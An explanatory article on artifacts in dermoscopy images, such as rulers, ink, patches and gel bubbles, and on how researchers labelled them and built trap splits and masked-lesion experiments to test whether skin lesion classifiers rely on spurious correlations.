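# Artifact-labelled dermoscopy images and the trap splits built from them to test skin lesion classifiers

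## What are dermoscopy artifacts, and why might a classifier learn from them?

A dermoscopy artifact is anything in a magnified photograph of the skin that comes from taking the picture or preparing the skin and is not part of the lesion, the mole or growth being examined. Typical artifacts are rulers, pen marks and bubbles in gel. A computer program that sorts these photographs into cancerous and harmless lesions can learn from artifacts, which reflect the photographer's habits, instead of from signs of disease. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled artifacts by hand in two public image collections. They used the labels to build trap splits, which divide the images so that the correlation between artifacts and diagnosis in training is reversed in testing.

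### Dermoscopy and melanoma

Dermoscopy is the examination of skin through a dermatoscope, a magnifier (usually tenfold) with its own light and often a transparent plate that rests on the skin. Light reflected off the skin's surface hides the structures underneath. Older instruments remove this glare with a layer of oil or gel between the plate and the skin, while many newer ones use polarised light and can work without the liquid. A camera attached to the instrument records the lesion and some of the skin around it.

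Doctors use dermoscopy mainly to find melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells. Other skin cancers are more common, but melanoma accounts for 75% of deaths from skin tumours, according to *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large image collection from Barcelona. Some common benign lesions look a lot like melanoma. A nevus, or ordinary mole, grows from the same cells. Typical nevi are more symmetric in colour and structure than melanomas, but atypical ones can be irregular too. A seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth more common with age, may be anything from tan to black. The doctor has to decide whether to cut out tissue for a pathologist to examine (a biopsy).

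A skin lesion classifier takes an image and returns a score for how likely the lesion is to be malignant. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Training adjusts their internal numbers until the scores fit the diagnoses that come with the images, without anyone programming in rules about symmetry or colour.

### How each artifact gets into the picture

The Campinas labels cover seven artifacts: rulers, ink markings, patches, gel borders, gel bubbles, dark corners and hair. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) kept the same seven in *DermArtifactDB*, a later and larger labelling effort, and described what each looks like.

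A ruler is used to record the lesion's size. Diameter is the D in the ABCDE rule that doctors use for suspicious lesions (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution), and Dermatology Times describes 6 mm as a useful benchmark for pigmented lesions. Often the image shows only a strip of the scale or a few graduation marks. Ink comes from the pen a doctor uses to mark a site for surgery, and appears as blue, black or violet lines and dots. Patches are coloured adhesive markers on the skin beside the lesion.

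Air trapped in the gel forms small bright circles with a sharp rim, and the edge of the gel pool can show as a bright ring near the border of the image. Either one is also a clue to the type of dermatoscope used, since a polarised one needs no gel.

Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular, so the light falls off towards the edges. Sometimes the result is a complete black frame, which the review *Computer Aided Diagnostic Support System for Skin Cancer* attributes to digitisation. Unlike the other artifacts, hair belongs to the patient. It counts as an artifact here because the labels include it and because it lies across the lesion without being part of it.

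### The image collections

Most of the images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). It maintains the ISIC Archive, a public collection of dermoscopy images from clinics around the world, and since 2016 it has run challenges in which research teams compete on the same set of images. Research on artifacts often uses two of these challenge sets.

Tasks 1 and 2 of the 2018 challenge used 2,594 training images. Entrants had to outline the lesion in Task 1 and locate structures inside it in Task 2, so every image comes with a mask showing which pixels belong to the lesion. The classes are melanoma, nevus and seborrheic keratosis.

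The 2019 training set is about ten times as large, with 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories. *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* reports 4,522 melanomas and 12,875 nevi among them. ISIC lists three sources: the Barcelona collection; HAM10000, which comes mainly from Vienna and Queensland; and the MSK images, from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is a teaching resource with more than 1,000 cases. Its public version is called Derm7pt, after a seven-point checklist for diagnosing melanoma. Each case has a dermoscopic image and a clinical one, a photograph taken without a dermatoscope. The Campinas group used 872 of the dermoscopic images and 839 of the clinical ones, in the same three classes as the 2018 set.

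None of these collections is a random sample of patients. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, point out that the proportions of each class in the Archive and the Atlas do not match any real population. Melanomas are a tiny fraction of all moles in ordinary practice, so a classifier trained on images in those proportions would have almost no melanomas to learn from.

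The collections also differ in their artifacts. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled 19,000 images from the 2019 set and found hair in 56.8%, gel bubbles in 37.2%, dark corners in 32.7% and rulers in 20.3%. In Derm7pt, gel bubbles appear in 76.2% of images and dark corners in only 1.7%. These figures include every image with any visible trace of the artifact, so one thin hair at the edge counts the same as hair covering the lesion.

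### How an artifact comes to follow the diagnosis

An artifact can mislead a classifier when the doctor's opinion of a lesion affects what goes into the picture. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions, and attributes this to doctors often wanting a reference for size once they have judged a lesion cancerous. A classifier that responds to the ruler is therefore copying a judgment the doctor has already made. If doctors put a ruler in every picture, or in pictures chosen at random, it would still be a nuisance, but it would not indicate the diagnosis.

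Ink can work the same way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) notes that dermatologists' skin markings may correlate with the severity of the lesion, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a theoretical risk that the more suspicious-looking lesions are the ones with a surgical outline. Both are unmeasured conjectures about clinical habit, but the way lesions in a data set are diagnosed makes them plausible. In the Barcelona collection, every melanoma was diagnosed from excised tissue, as Hernández-Pérez and colleagues report, whereas two experienced dermatologists could diagnose a benign lesion by looking at it. Every melanoma therefore went to surgery at some point, and the ink is used to mark lesions for surgery.

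Artifacts can also become associated with melanoma through the choice of hospitals, without any doctor acting on a suspicion. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, draws the problem as a causal graph. The patient's condition determines the look of the lesion and the biopsy result, while the hospital's way of taking pictures determines the artifacts. The two are linked by which hospitals contribute to the data set. If a data set pools images from a hospital that sees many melanomas and one that sees few, any quirk of the first hospital's equipment becomes associated with melanoma.

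In the 2019 set, the melanoma rate differs between sources. Barcelona's hospital is a referral centre for high-risk patients, and 2,857 of its 12,413 training images (23%) show melanoma. Subtracting those from the set's totals leaves 1,665 melanomas in the other 12,918 images (13%). Smaller batches can be even more uneven. The ISIC Archive describes one batch, MSK-5, as 111 seborrheic keratoses from patients at a clinical visit, none of them biopsied. Any feature found only in those images because of how they were made would perfectly predict a benign lesion.

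Hair may correlate with the diagnosis because both are related to the patient's age. In the Barcelona training images, the average age is 60.5 years for melanoma and 43.4 for nevi, and hair varies with age, as well as with sex and part of the body.

All of these links are spurious correlations, which are statistical links between an image feature and the diagnosis that hold in the data set but cannot be relied on elsewhere. A spurious correlation can still have a real cause within the data set. For example, rulers may appear more often in images of cancer in a given archive for a good reason, but the link will vanish in a clinic where the staff measure every lesion.

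### Measuring the link

Whether an image has a ruler and whether its lesion is malignant are both yes/no questions, so a two-by-two table holds everything there is to know about how they go together. Rieger and colleagues worked with 21,654 images from ISIC, 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign. By what they call a very rough count, 13% of the malignant and 5% of the benign images contained some kind of measure. In whole images that comes to:

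| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | *a* = 297 | *b* = 1,985 | 2,282 |
| Benign | *c* = 969 | *d* = 18,403 | 19,372 |
| Total | 1,266 | 20,388 | 21,654 |

The correlation between the two variables, known as the phi coefficient, is

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Phi is 0 when rulers are equally common in both classes, +1 when every malignant image has a ruler and no benign image does, and −1 in the opposite case. The Campinas papers report Spearman correlations, which compare ranks and equal phi when both variables are yes/no.

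When one class is much larger than the other, an artifact can be a very useful clue to the diagnosis even if the correlation between them is modest. For the ruler table, phi is only about 0.10, but 23% of the images with a ruler are malignant, against 10% of those without. In the same data, about half of the benign images contained a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did. Every image with a patch was therefore benign, but phi is only about −0.31 because so many benign images have no patch.

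The ruler figures are useful only as an illustration. They imply that about 6% of images contain a ruler, far below the 20.3% that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found in the 2019 set. The two sets of images differ, and a quick count could easily miss a single graduation mark at the edge of an image.

### Why training and testing favour the artifact

Standard training looks for the internal numbers $\theta$ that make the average error over all *n* training images as small as possible:

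$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its diagnosis and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output. The error $L$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. Training with this formula is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula has no term for where in the image the evidence came from, so the classifier can learn to use a patch as readily as a feature of the lesion if both lower the error equally.

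Using the patches can lower a classifier's error a good deal. On Rieger and colleagues' data, a classifier that ignores the image and predicts the overall malignancy rate of 10.5% for every lesion has an average error of 0.34. If it instead predicts 0% for images with a patch and 19% for the rest, its average error falls by a fifth, to 0.27, even though it still uses no information from the lesion.

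This would appear as progress on the usual test. Researchers in this field mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Suppose two malignant images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The malignant image scores higher in five of the six malignant–benign pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed.

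A classifier that used only rulers would have an AUC of 0.54 on the counts above. One that used only patches would have an AUC of 0.75, because the half of the benign images with a patch would rank below every malignant image and the other half would tie with them.

Those scores would stay almost the same on a random test split, in which researchers shuffle one pool of images and set aside a part, say 30%, for testing. Apart from chance differences, rulers and patches appear with each diagnosis at the same rates in the training and test images. If two classifiers use the lesion itself equally well, the one that also uses the patches will usually score higher, and Bissoto and colleagues warn that a network free of such biases may well score worse than a biased one on the same test set. Repeated photographs can add to the problem. The full Barcelona collection has 18,946 images of only 5,583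 lesions, so shuffling individual images can put one picture of a lesion in the training set and another, with the same pen mark, in the test set.

Testing on a collection from another clinic helps only partly. That clinic may have different habits, but it may also share some of them, and because the lesions, cameras and patients change too, a drop in the score is hard to attribute to artifacts. A more direct test of the patch-reading classifier would reverse the link between patches and diagnosis. If half of the malignant images had a patch and none of the benign ones did, its AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. A trap split deliberately creates this kind of reversal within a single pool of images.

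## What was labelled, and how closely do the artifacts follow the diagnosis?

Researchers need to know which artifacts appear in each image before they can reverse the link between artifacts and diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues inspected the 2,594 images of the 2018 ISIC set and the 872 dermoscopic images of the Atlas and marked each of the seven artifacts as present or absent, giving about 24,000 yes/no labels. They wanted to explain a result from a year earlier, when Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues had found that classifiers still did much better than chance with a black box covering the lesion, so something in the rest of the image had to be related to the diagnosis.

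### What the labels record

Bissoto and colleagues define each category only by a name and an example picture. The names add only a little detail. Ink markings include stains as well as drawn lines, and Avila (2021), in *7 Years at the Vanguard of Skin Lesion Analysis*, calls the patches "color marker", which suggests the category excludes dressings.

A yes/no label leaves out the size, position and style of an artifact, so rulers from different hospitals all get the same label. This could hide a stronger link, because one hospital's ruler may predict the diagnosis much better than rulers in general. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* that the rulers in the Atlas look different from those in the ISIC images.

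The 2020 paper credits João Cardenuto with the annotation tool. Bissoto and colleagues do not report how many people labelled the images, what rules they followed in doubtful cases or how often two labellers agreed. For comparison, *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Limeros, 2022) defines its four categories and reports an average chance-corrected agreement of over 70%.

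One version of the label files has an eighth column, "vasc". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that remove a chosen concept from a network's internal representation of an image, uses files from the repository of *Discover and Cure* (2023), an earlier method for countering spurious correlations. *SwordBench* lists "vasc" as an artifact but doesn't define it. *Discover and Cure* and the Campinas papers count seven artifacts.

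The label "vasc" is probably short for "vascular". It cannot stand for the diagnosis of a vascular lesion, which is a class in the 2019 set, because the 2018 set has no such class and 158 of the 494 images with this label are malignant. It may mean visible blood vessels, but that is a guess. If so, it describes the lesion itself and is not an artifact, and a method that made a classifier ignore it would remove a sign that doctors use.

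### Correlations with malignancy

None of the seven artifacts follows the diagnosis closely. The table shows the Spearman correlations from Bissoto and colleagues' workshop slides. The other columns come from adding the training and test counts in *SwordBench*, which together cover all 2,594 images. Going by that paper's percentages, about 519 images are malignant and 2,075 benign.

| Artifact | Images with it | Share of malignant images | Share of benign images | Correlation with malignancy |
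|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 1,283 | 59% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Dark corners | 959 | 45% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Gel bubbles | 1,268 | 50% | 49% | 0.01 |
| Ink | 442 | 12% | 18% | −0.07 |
| Hair | 1,517 | 51% | 60% | −0.08 |
| Gel borders | 678 | 17% | 28% | −0.10 |
| Patches | 187 | 0.4% | 9% | −0.13 |

With this many images, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.04 in either direction. The correlation for gel bubbles is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the other six are probably real but small. A classifier that used only the ruler would have an AUC of 0.56, and no other artifact in the table would do better.

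Rulers are associated with malignant lesions, as Rieger and colleagues had found. Ink is more common beside benign lesions, which counts against the conjecture that doctors mainly mark the lesions they suspect. Patches follow the diagnosis most closely, since 185 of the 187 images with a patch are benign. A classifier that called all of those lesions benign would make just two errors, but patches appear in only 7% of the images.

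The undefined "vasc" column has a correlation of about 0.15 with the diagnosis, larger than any of the seven artifacts. This would make sense if the column records a feature of the lesion.

### Why might such weak links matter?

Correlations this small do not obviously explain how a classifier could do well without seeing the lesion. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues suggested two explanations and noted that both could be true.

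One possibility is that a network combines many weak clues. As a rough estimate from the counts in the table, the best possible use of all seven labels would give an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the ruler alone, if the artifacts occurred independently of one another within each class. They are not independent (gel borders and gel bubbles both need gel, for example), so the true figure could be higher or lower.

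A later experiment by the same group makes this explanation more plausible than it looked in 2020. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) added a coloured square to the border of every image in a melanoma data set and varied how closely its colour followed the diagnosis. At the weakest setting, 52% of the images in one class had the first colour and 48% had the second, with the proportions swapped in the other class. At the strongest setting, the split was 80% to 20%. They then tested the classifiers on images with a different relationship between colour and diagnosis. Performance fell steadily as the link in training grew stronger, with a visible drop already between 52% and 60%.

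Rulers are within that range. They appear in 59% of malignant images and 47% of benign ones, the same 12-point gap that the 56% setting produces (56% against 44%). But the squares were probably easier to learn than a real ruler, because every image had one, it took up about 8% of the picture, and it was always a shade of one of two colours.

The other explanation is that the networks use clues nobody labelled. Cameras and procedures may differ in ways that a person cannot see but a network can easily pick up. Bissoto and colleagues thought this explanation more probable. Their labels cannot test it, because they record only what a person can see, and the experiment with coloured squares is not evidence against it. In their 2023 slides for *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues still ask how to deal with biases that are spread evenly over the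 whole image, such as those from different acquisition devices.

According to the same slides, the correlations are so weak that a classifier that stops using artifacts will score almost the same on an ordinary test. Researchers who want to see the difference therefore have to amplify the correlations first.

### Can a network see the artifacts?

A classifier can use a weak clue only if it can find that clue in the image. To check whether the artifacts could be detected, Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to detect each one, using the same architecture (Inception-v4) as one of their diagnostic classifiers. Here the AUC measures how well a detector ranks images with the artifact above images without it.

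They also trained detectors on images in which a black box over the lesion covered 90% of the pixels. They tested ISIC-trained detectors on the Atlas, which has no gel borders or patches.

| Artifact | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas, whole image | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | – | – |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
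| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Gel borders | 0.934 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.633 |

On whole ISIC images, every detector except the one for gel bubbles scores above 0.93. Covering 90% of the image barely changes the score for patches, presumably because a bright sticker beside the lesion still shows in the margin. The other detectors' scores drop by 0.10 to 0.16 but stay well above chance.

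The detectors do much worse on the Atlas, particularly for the two artifacts that people add on purpose. The ruler detector's score falls from 0.982 to 0.703 and the ink detector's from 0.978 to 0.757. The scores for hair and gel bubbles, which should look much the same anywhere, fall by only about 0.06 to 0.07. The different style of ruler in the Atlas probably explains part of the drop.

The detectors may also have learned shortcuts. If most of the ink in the ISIC images came from one clinic, a network could score well by recognising that clinic's photographs without detecting the ink. On covered images, ink detection scores 0.814 on ISIC but 0.501, which is chance level, on the Atlas. A shortcut would fit this gap, but the gap does not prove it, because ink may lie closer to the lesion in the Atlas, where the box would hide it.

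The odd result for dark corners, where covering most of the image seems to help on the Atlas, is probably noise. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found dark corners in only 1.7% of the images in that collection. At that rate, the 872 images would include about 15 with dark corners, too few to measure an AUC precisely.

Bissoto and colleagues contrast these scores with the difficulty networks have with real signs of disease. In Task 2 of the 2018 challenge, the best entry at locating structures inside the lesion reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.3. (The index is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.) Outlining a structure pixel by pixel is much harder than deciding whether a picture contains a ruler, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much easier artifacts are to learn.

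### Detecting an artifact and using it

A high detector score means that the image contains information about the artifact and that a network can learn to extract it when trained on artifact labels. A diagnostic classifier is trained to predict malignancy instead, so its training encourages it to use an artifact only as far as that helps the prediction, and only if it cannot get the same information more easily from something else. For example, a network can detect gel bubbles fairly well, with an AUC of 0.853, but their correlation with malignancy is 0.01, so the label on its own is almost useless to a classifier.

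Bissoto and colleagues also checked whether the diagnostic classifiers had learned to represent artifacts. They picked images with a conspicuous artifact, such as dark corners or ink, and searched for the other images with the most similar internal features in the classifier. If the classifier had a feature for dark corners, the nearest images should mostly have had dark corners too.

For a classifier trained on ordinary images, the images nearest to the query images shared an oval outline rather than a single type of artifact. The outline could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. This suggests that the network's features do not match the seven human categories very well, and that an artifact can affect a diagnosis by resembling something else. The evidence is weak because the query images were chosen by hand and the results were judged by eye.

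### Labels for the 2019 images

The group used the detectors to label the much larger 2019 ISIC set instead of labelling all of it by hand. Bissoto and colleagues had already run the detectors on the whole set in 2020, hoping that more data would help them remove bias. It did not improve their results, and they listed it among their failed attempts.

The idea worked better two years later. Bissoto and colleagues again trained one Inception-v4 network per artifact on the hand labels for the 2018 set, then used it to label the 2019 images for that artifact. After leaving out the carcinomas, they had 20,602 images with inferred labels, and most of the group's later work on trap splits uses this larger set. They call the labels "noisy (inferred)", but *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* describes the 2019 images simply as annotated, so a reader could easily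 mistake the inferred labels for hand labels.

The share of wrong labels must differ a lot between artifacts. As a rough guide, if a detector's scores for images with and without the artifact follow two bell curves of the same width, with the cut-off halfway between them, then an AUC of 0.982, the figure for rulers, means about 7% of the labels are wrong. For gel bubbles, with an AUC of 0.853, about 23% are wrong. These error rates apply to images like those in the 2018 set. The drop on the Atlas suggests that the rate would be higher for images from unfamiliar clinics.

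Bissoto and colleagues also report how the inferred labels correlate with melanoma in a random split of the 2019 images, with slightly different values for the training and test parts. The pattern is close to that of the hand labels:

| Artifact | 2018 set, hand labels | 2019 set, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | about 0.05 |
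| Ink | −0.07 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.11 |
| Patches | −0.13 | −0.14 to −0.15 |

Only the correlation for ink changes sign, and it is close to zero in both sets. The slightly stronger correlations for rulers and dark corners could be real, since the 2019 set draws on more sources, or they could come from detector errors. Random errors would weaken a correlation. But if a ruler detector partly responds to features of a clinic's images instead of the ruler, its errors will follow that clinic's mix of diagnoses, and the correlation will partly reflect the clinic.

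### Marking where the artifacts are

These labels all record whether an artifact is present, but not where it is. Bissoto treats presence and location as separate kinds of annotation. Presence labels are enough to build a trap split, which only requires sorting images into groups. Knowing where a ruler is helps to stop a classifier from using it in a particular image.

For *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto and colleagues therefore went back to labelling by hand. They placed points on the dark corners, rulers, ink and patches in the test images of their trap splits, to steer a trained classifier away from those places. They left out hair, gel bubbles and gel borders, which are hard to mark with a few points. Hair can run across the whole image, and bubbles can be scattered anywhere in the gel. Full outlines would avoid this problem. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*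 (2026) provides them for some artifacts in the 2019 set, but it combines hair and rulers in one mask.

Bissoto's doctoral thesis, *Avaliação e mitigação de vieses em análise de lesões de pele* (2024), reports that over 10,000 of the 2019 images have marked locations. The test set of one split has about 6,200 images, so the marked locations must cover more than one split.

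## Can a classifier recognise melanoma when the lesion is hidden?

A classifier can recognise melanoma to some extent when the lesion is hidden. In the 2019 experiment that prompted the artifact labels, Bissoto and colleagues put a large black box over the lesion in every image and trained a network on what was left. The network still ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion about 71% of the time, and artifacts are only one possible explanation.

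### Hiding the lesion step by step

The experiment took away, one after another, the features that doctors look for in a lesion. Bissoto and colleagues prepared four versions of each image:

- The full image.
- The lesion blacked out. Its colours and internal structures are gone, but its outline is still there.
- A black box that just covers the lesion. The outline is gone, but the height and width of the box still give away the lesion's size.
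- A black box of at least 250 by 250 pixels, in a picture of 299 by 299. A box this large covers 70% of the picture, and its purpose was to hide the lesion's size as well.

The Atlas has no lesion masks, so the group used a segmentation network to draw them.

They trained separate Inception-v4 networks for each version and tested them on images altered in the same way. The ISIC results come from ten random splits of the 2018 set, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. For the Atlas results, they trained on the whole 2018 set and tested on the dermoscopic Atlas images, again ten times. The table shows the average AUCs.

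| Version | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Blacking out the lesion lowers the score the most, by about 0.09 on ISIC and 0.11 on the Atlas. The 2019 paper describes a further fall when the box hides the outline, and takes this as a sign that the outline was an essential feature. But on ISIC the difference is only 0.002, and the standard deviation between runs is nearly ten times that. The large box lowers the ISIC score by another 0.06 but makes no difference on the Atlas.

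As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on completely black images. Its AUC was 0.5, as it must be when every image gets the same score. The scores in the table therefore come from something in the pixels, not from the proportions of the two classes.

Whatever the classifier uses to recognise melanoma when the lesion is hidden carries over from ISIC to the Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the two collections may share the same bias. If so, that bias does not include patches or gel borders, which the Atlas lacks.

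The group also trained and tested within the Atlas, whose editors graded each case by how hard it is to diagnose. For the hardest cases, hiding the lesion barely changed the score, and Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the network had been using artifacts in those images even when the lesion was visible. That is possible, but each test set had only about 260 images across all the grades, which is few for comparing one grade with another.

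### The comparison with dermatologists

On the slides for their 2019 talk, Bissoto and colleagues put the 71% for the large box next to a score of 67% for 157 dermatologists. The two numbers are not comparable, so they don't show that a network that cannot see the lesion does better than doctors who can.

The 67% comes from Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*. They showed the doctors 100 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, 80 of nevi and 20 of melanomas, and asked in each case whether they would take a biopsy or reassure the patient. On average, the doctors chose a biopsy for 74.1% of the melanomas (the sensitivity) and reassurance for 60.0% of the nevi (the specificity). For yes/no answers, the AUC is simply the average of the two:

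$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}=\frac{0.741+0.600}{2}\approx 0.67$$

The networks were tested on different images from the dermatologists, and the choice of images matters a great deal. In a second test by Brinker and colleagues, 145 dermatologists averaged 0.77 on 100 clinical photographs, 0.10 above the average on the dermoscopy test. Dermoscopy normally helps doctors, so Brinker and colleagues attributed the difference to which nevi and melanomas happened to be in each test. The difference is more than twice the gap between the network and the dermatologists.

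The scoring also favoured the network because the network gave every image a graded score. A doctor who answers only yes or no cannot show that one suspicious lesion looks worse than another, so all such pairs count as ties. If the doctors' levels of suspicion followed bell curves of equal width for melanomas and nevi, their 74.1% and 60.0% would correspond to a graded AUC of about 0.74. This rough estimate is above the network's 0.711.

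More than half of the 157 were junior physicians, but experience made little difference in this test. Juniors scored 0.665 and senior physicians 0.677. Doctors do better in studies that follow real patients. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 11 such studies, in which dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2%, or an AUC of 0.77 by the same formula.

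The finding about hidden lesions does not depend on the dermatologists. An AUC of 0.711 is far above chance, and its source needs explaining.

### Replacing the background with an average

The black box hides the lesion but still gives clues about it. Bissoto and colleagues centred the box on the lesion, so it shows where the lesion was. When the lesion is far from the middle of the picture, part of the box falls outside the frame and the rest covers less than 70% of the picture. They also kept a box larger than 250 pixels wherever the lesion needed one, so the largest lesions can still be recognised by their boxes.

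In a 2020 follow-up experiment, Bissoto and colleagues tested how much these clues help the networks. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, replaced everything outside the lesion with the result in both the training and test images, and trained the networks again. In the versions with a hidden lesion, every image was now a black shape on the same background, and only the shape differed.

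| Version | What still differs between images | ISIC | ISIC to Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | The lesion | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | Outline, size and position of the lesion | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Box over the lesion | Height, width and position of the box | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large box | Position of the box, and its size for very large lesions | 0.598 | 0.641 |

The network scores 0.727 on a black silhouette against a constant background, not far below its 0.773 when real skin surrounds the same silhouette. Much of what it learned from the blacked-out images could therefore have come from the lesion's outline and size, which are legitimate signs of melanoma. The score is still 0.670 with a plain rectangle.

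For the large box, the ISIC score falls from 0.711 to 0.598. The strip of real picture around the box therefore adds about 0.11, which is good evidence that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis. But the box alone still accounts for nearly half of the original lead over chance. On the Atlas, it accounts for about two thirds, and the surroundings add only 0.07. These shares are approximate because the box and the surroundings may provide some of the same information. The Atlas figures also depend on masks drawn by a network, some of which will be wrong.

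It is hard to say whether the box gives a classifier medical information or information about how the photograph was taken. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, but a lesion's size in the picture also depends on the magnification, and Bissoto and colleagues note that no guideline keeps this the same from one case to another. A lesion's position can also indicate an artifact. They found that a box-trained network treated pictures with patches as similar, although the average background hid the patches. The lesions in these pictures were all in the left part of the frame, presumably because the photographer had moved the camera to fit the patch in.

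### Is there medical information in the surrounding skin?

In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues argued that the large box hides everything a doctor could use. The standard checklists score a lesion's symmetry, border, colour, diameter and internal structures, all of which the box is supposed to cover. The researchers thought the edges of the picture were unlikely to contain anything medically meaningful, because no checklist has an entry for them. That left the way the pictures were taken as the probable explanation.

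The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the skin around a lesion is uninformative because the checklists leave it out. A checklist contains what doctors have learned to look for in a lesion, which may not be everything associated with melanoma. The surrounding skin can show wrinkles, sun damage or the ridges of a palm, which reflect the patient's age and the part of the body, and both are related to the diagnosis. In the patient data that *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) describes, most skin conditions up to the age of 40 were benign, and malignant ones became much more common after 70. A doctor would normally know the patient's age and take it into account.

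Some evidence suggests that classifiers respond to the part of the body a lesion is on. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, according to Bissoto's 2024 slides, classifiers recognised on average 80% of melanomas on palms and soles but 70% of melanomas overall. Bissoto suggests that this was because lesions on palms and soles were more often melanoma in the training images. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, a model that handles both text and images gave lower probabilities of malignancy when an artificially generated picture showed a face or scalp than when it showed plain skin. Neither experiment hid the lesion, so they show only that the part of the body can matter.

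*CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for making skin classifiers fairer, takes the opposite view, that healthy skin holds no diagnostic information, though its tone can become a shortcut if one diagnosis is photographed more often on lighter skin. The disagreement is partly about what should count as diagnostic. The link between age and melanoma holds in most clinics, so a network that estimates age from the skin is using a real risk factor, though not a sign of disease in the lesion. A link between skin tone and melanoma would be spurious if it came from which hospitals supplied the pictures.

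By 2020 Bissoto and colleagues had become less certain themselves. One reason they gave for keeping the background was that the surrounding skin might contain legitimate information. They labelled the artifacts to separate them from any such information.

A more direct test would be to train a model on only the seven yes/no artifact labels, without the images, and measure how well it predicts melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues do not report such a model. The rough estimate of 0.67 from the label counts suggests that artifacts could explain a good part of the 0.711, but a network might get the same score from other clues, such as skin or framing.

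### Does a network use the surroundings when it can see the lesion?

A network trained on boxed images can learn only from the surroundings, but one trained on full images may rely on them much less. The average-background experiment supports this, since replacing the background while the lesion stays visible lowers the ISIC score by 0.048, less than half the fall for the large box. At the 2020 workshop, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that ordinary models are "less biased than previously thought (but they are still biased)".

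Even the 0.048 is an imprecise measure of the use of artifacts. Hair and bubbles that lie across the lesion remain after the background is removed, and the network can no longer compare the lesion's colour with that of the normal skin around it. Earlier work reviewed in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) found this comparison to be an important feature, and the paper itself reports significantly worse results after removing all of the background.

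A more recent experiment points the same way. Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, trained classifiers to distinguish the seven diagnoses in HAM10000. Balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes) was 72.0% with the whole image and 65.7% with only the lesion region. So the surroundings help, but neither experiment can separate the effect of artifacts from that of useful context.

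Heat maps mark the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, applied three kinds to the same network and the same 40 images. Judged by eye, the map lay mostly or entirely off the lesion in 17 images with Grad-CAM, 11 with RISE and 4 with Sobol'. Because the maps disagree this much about one network, they cannot settle the question.

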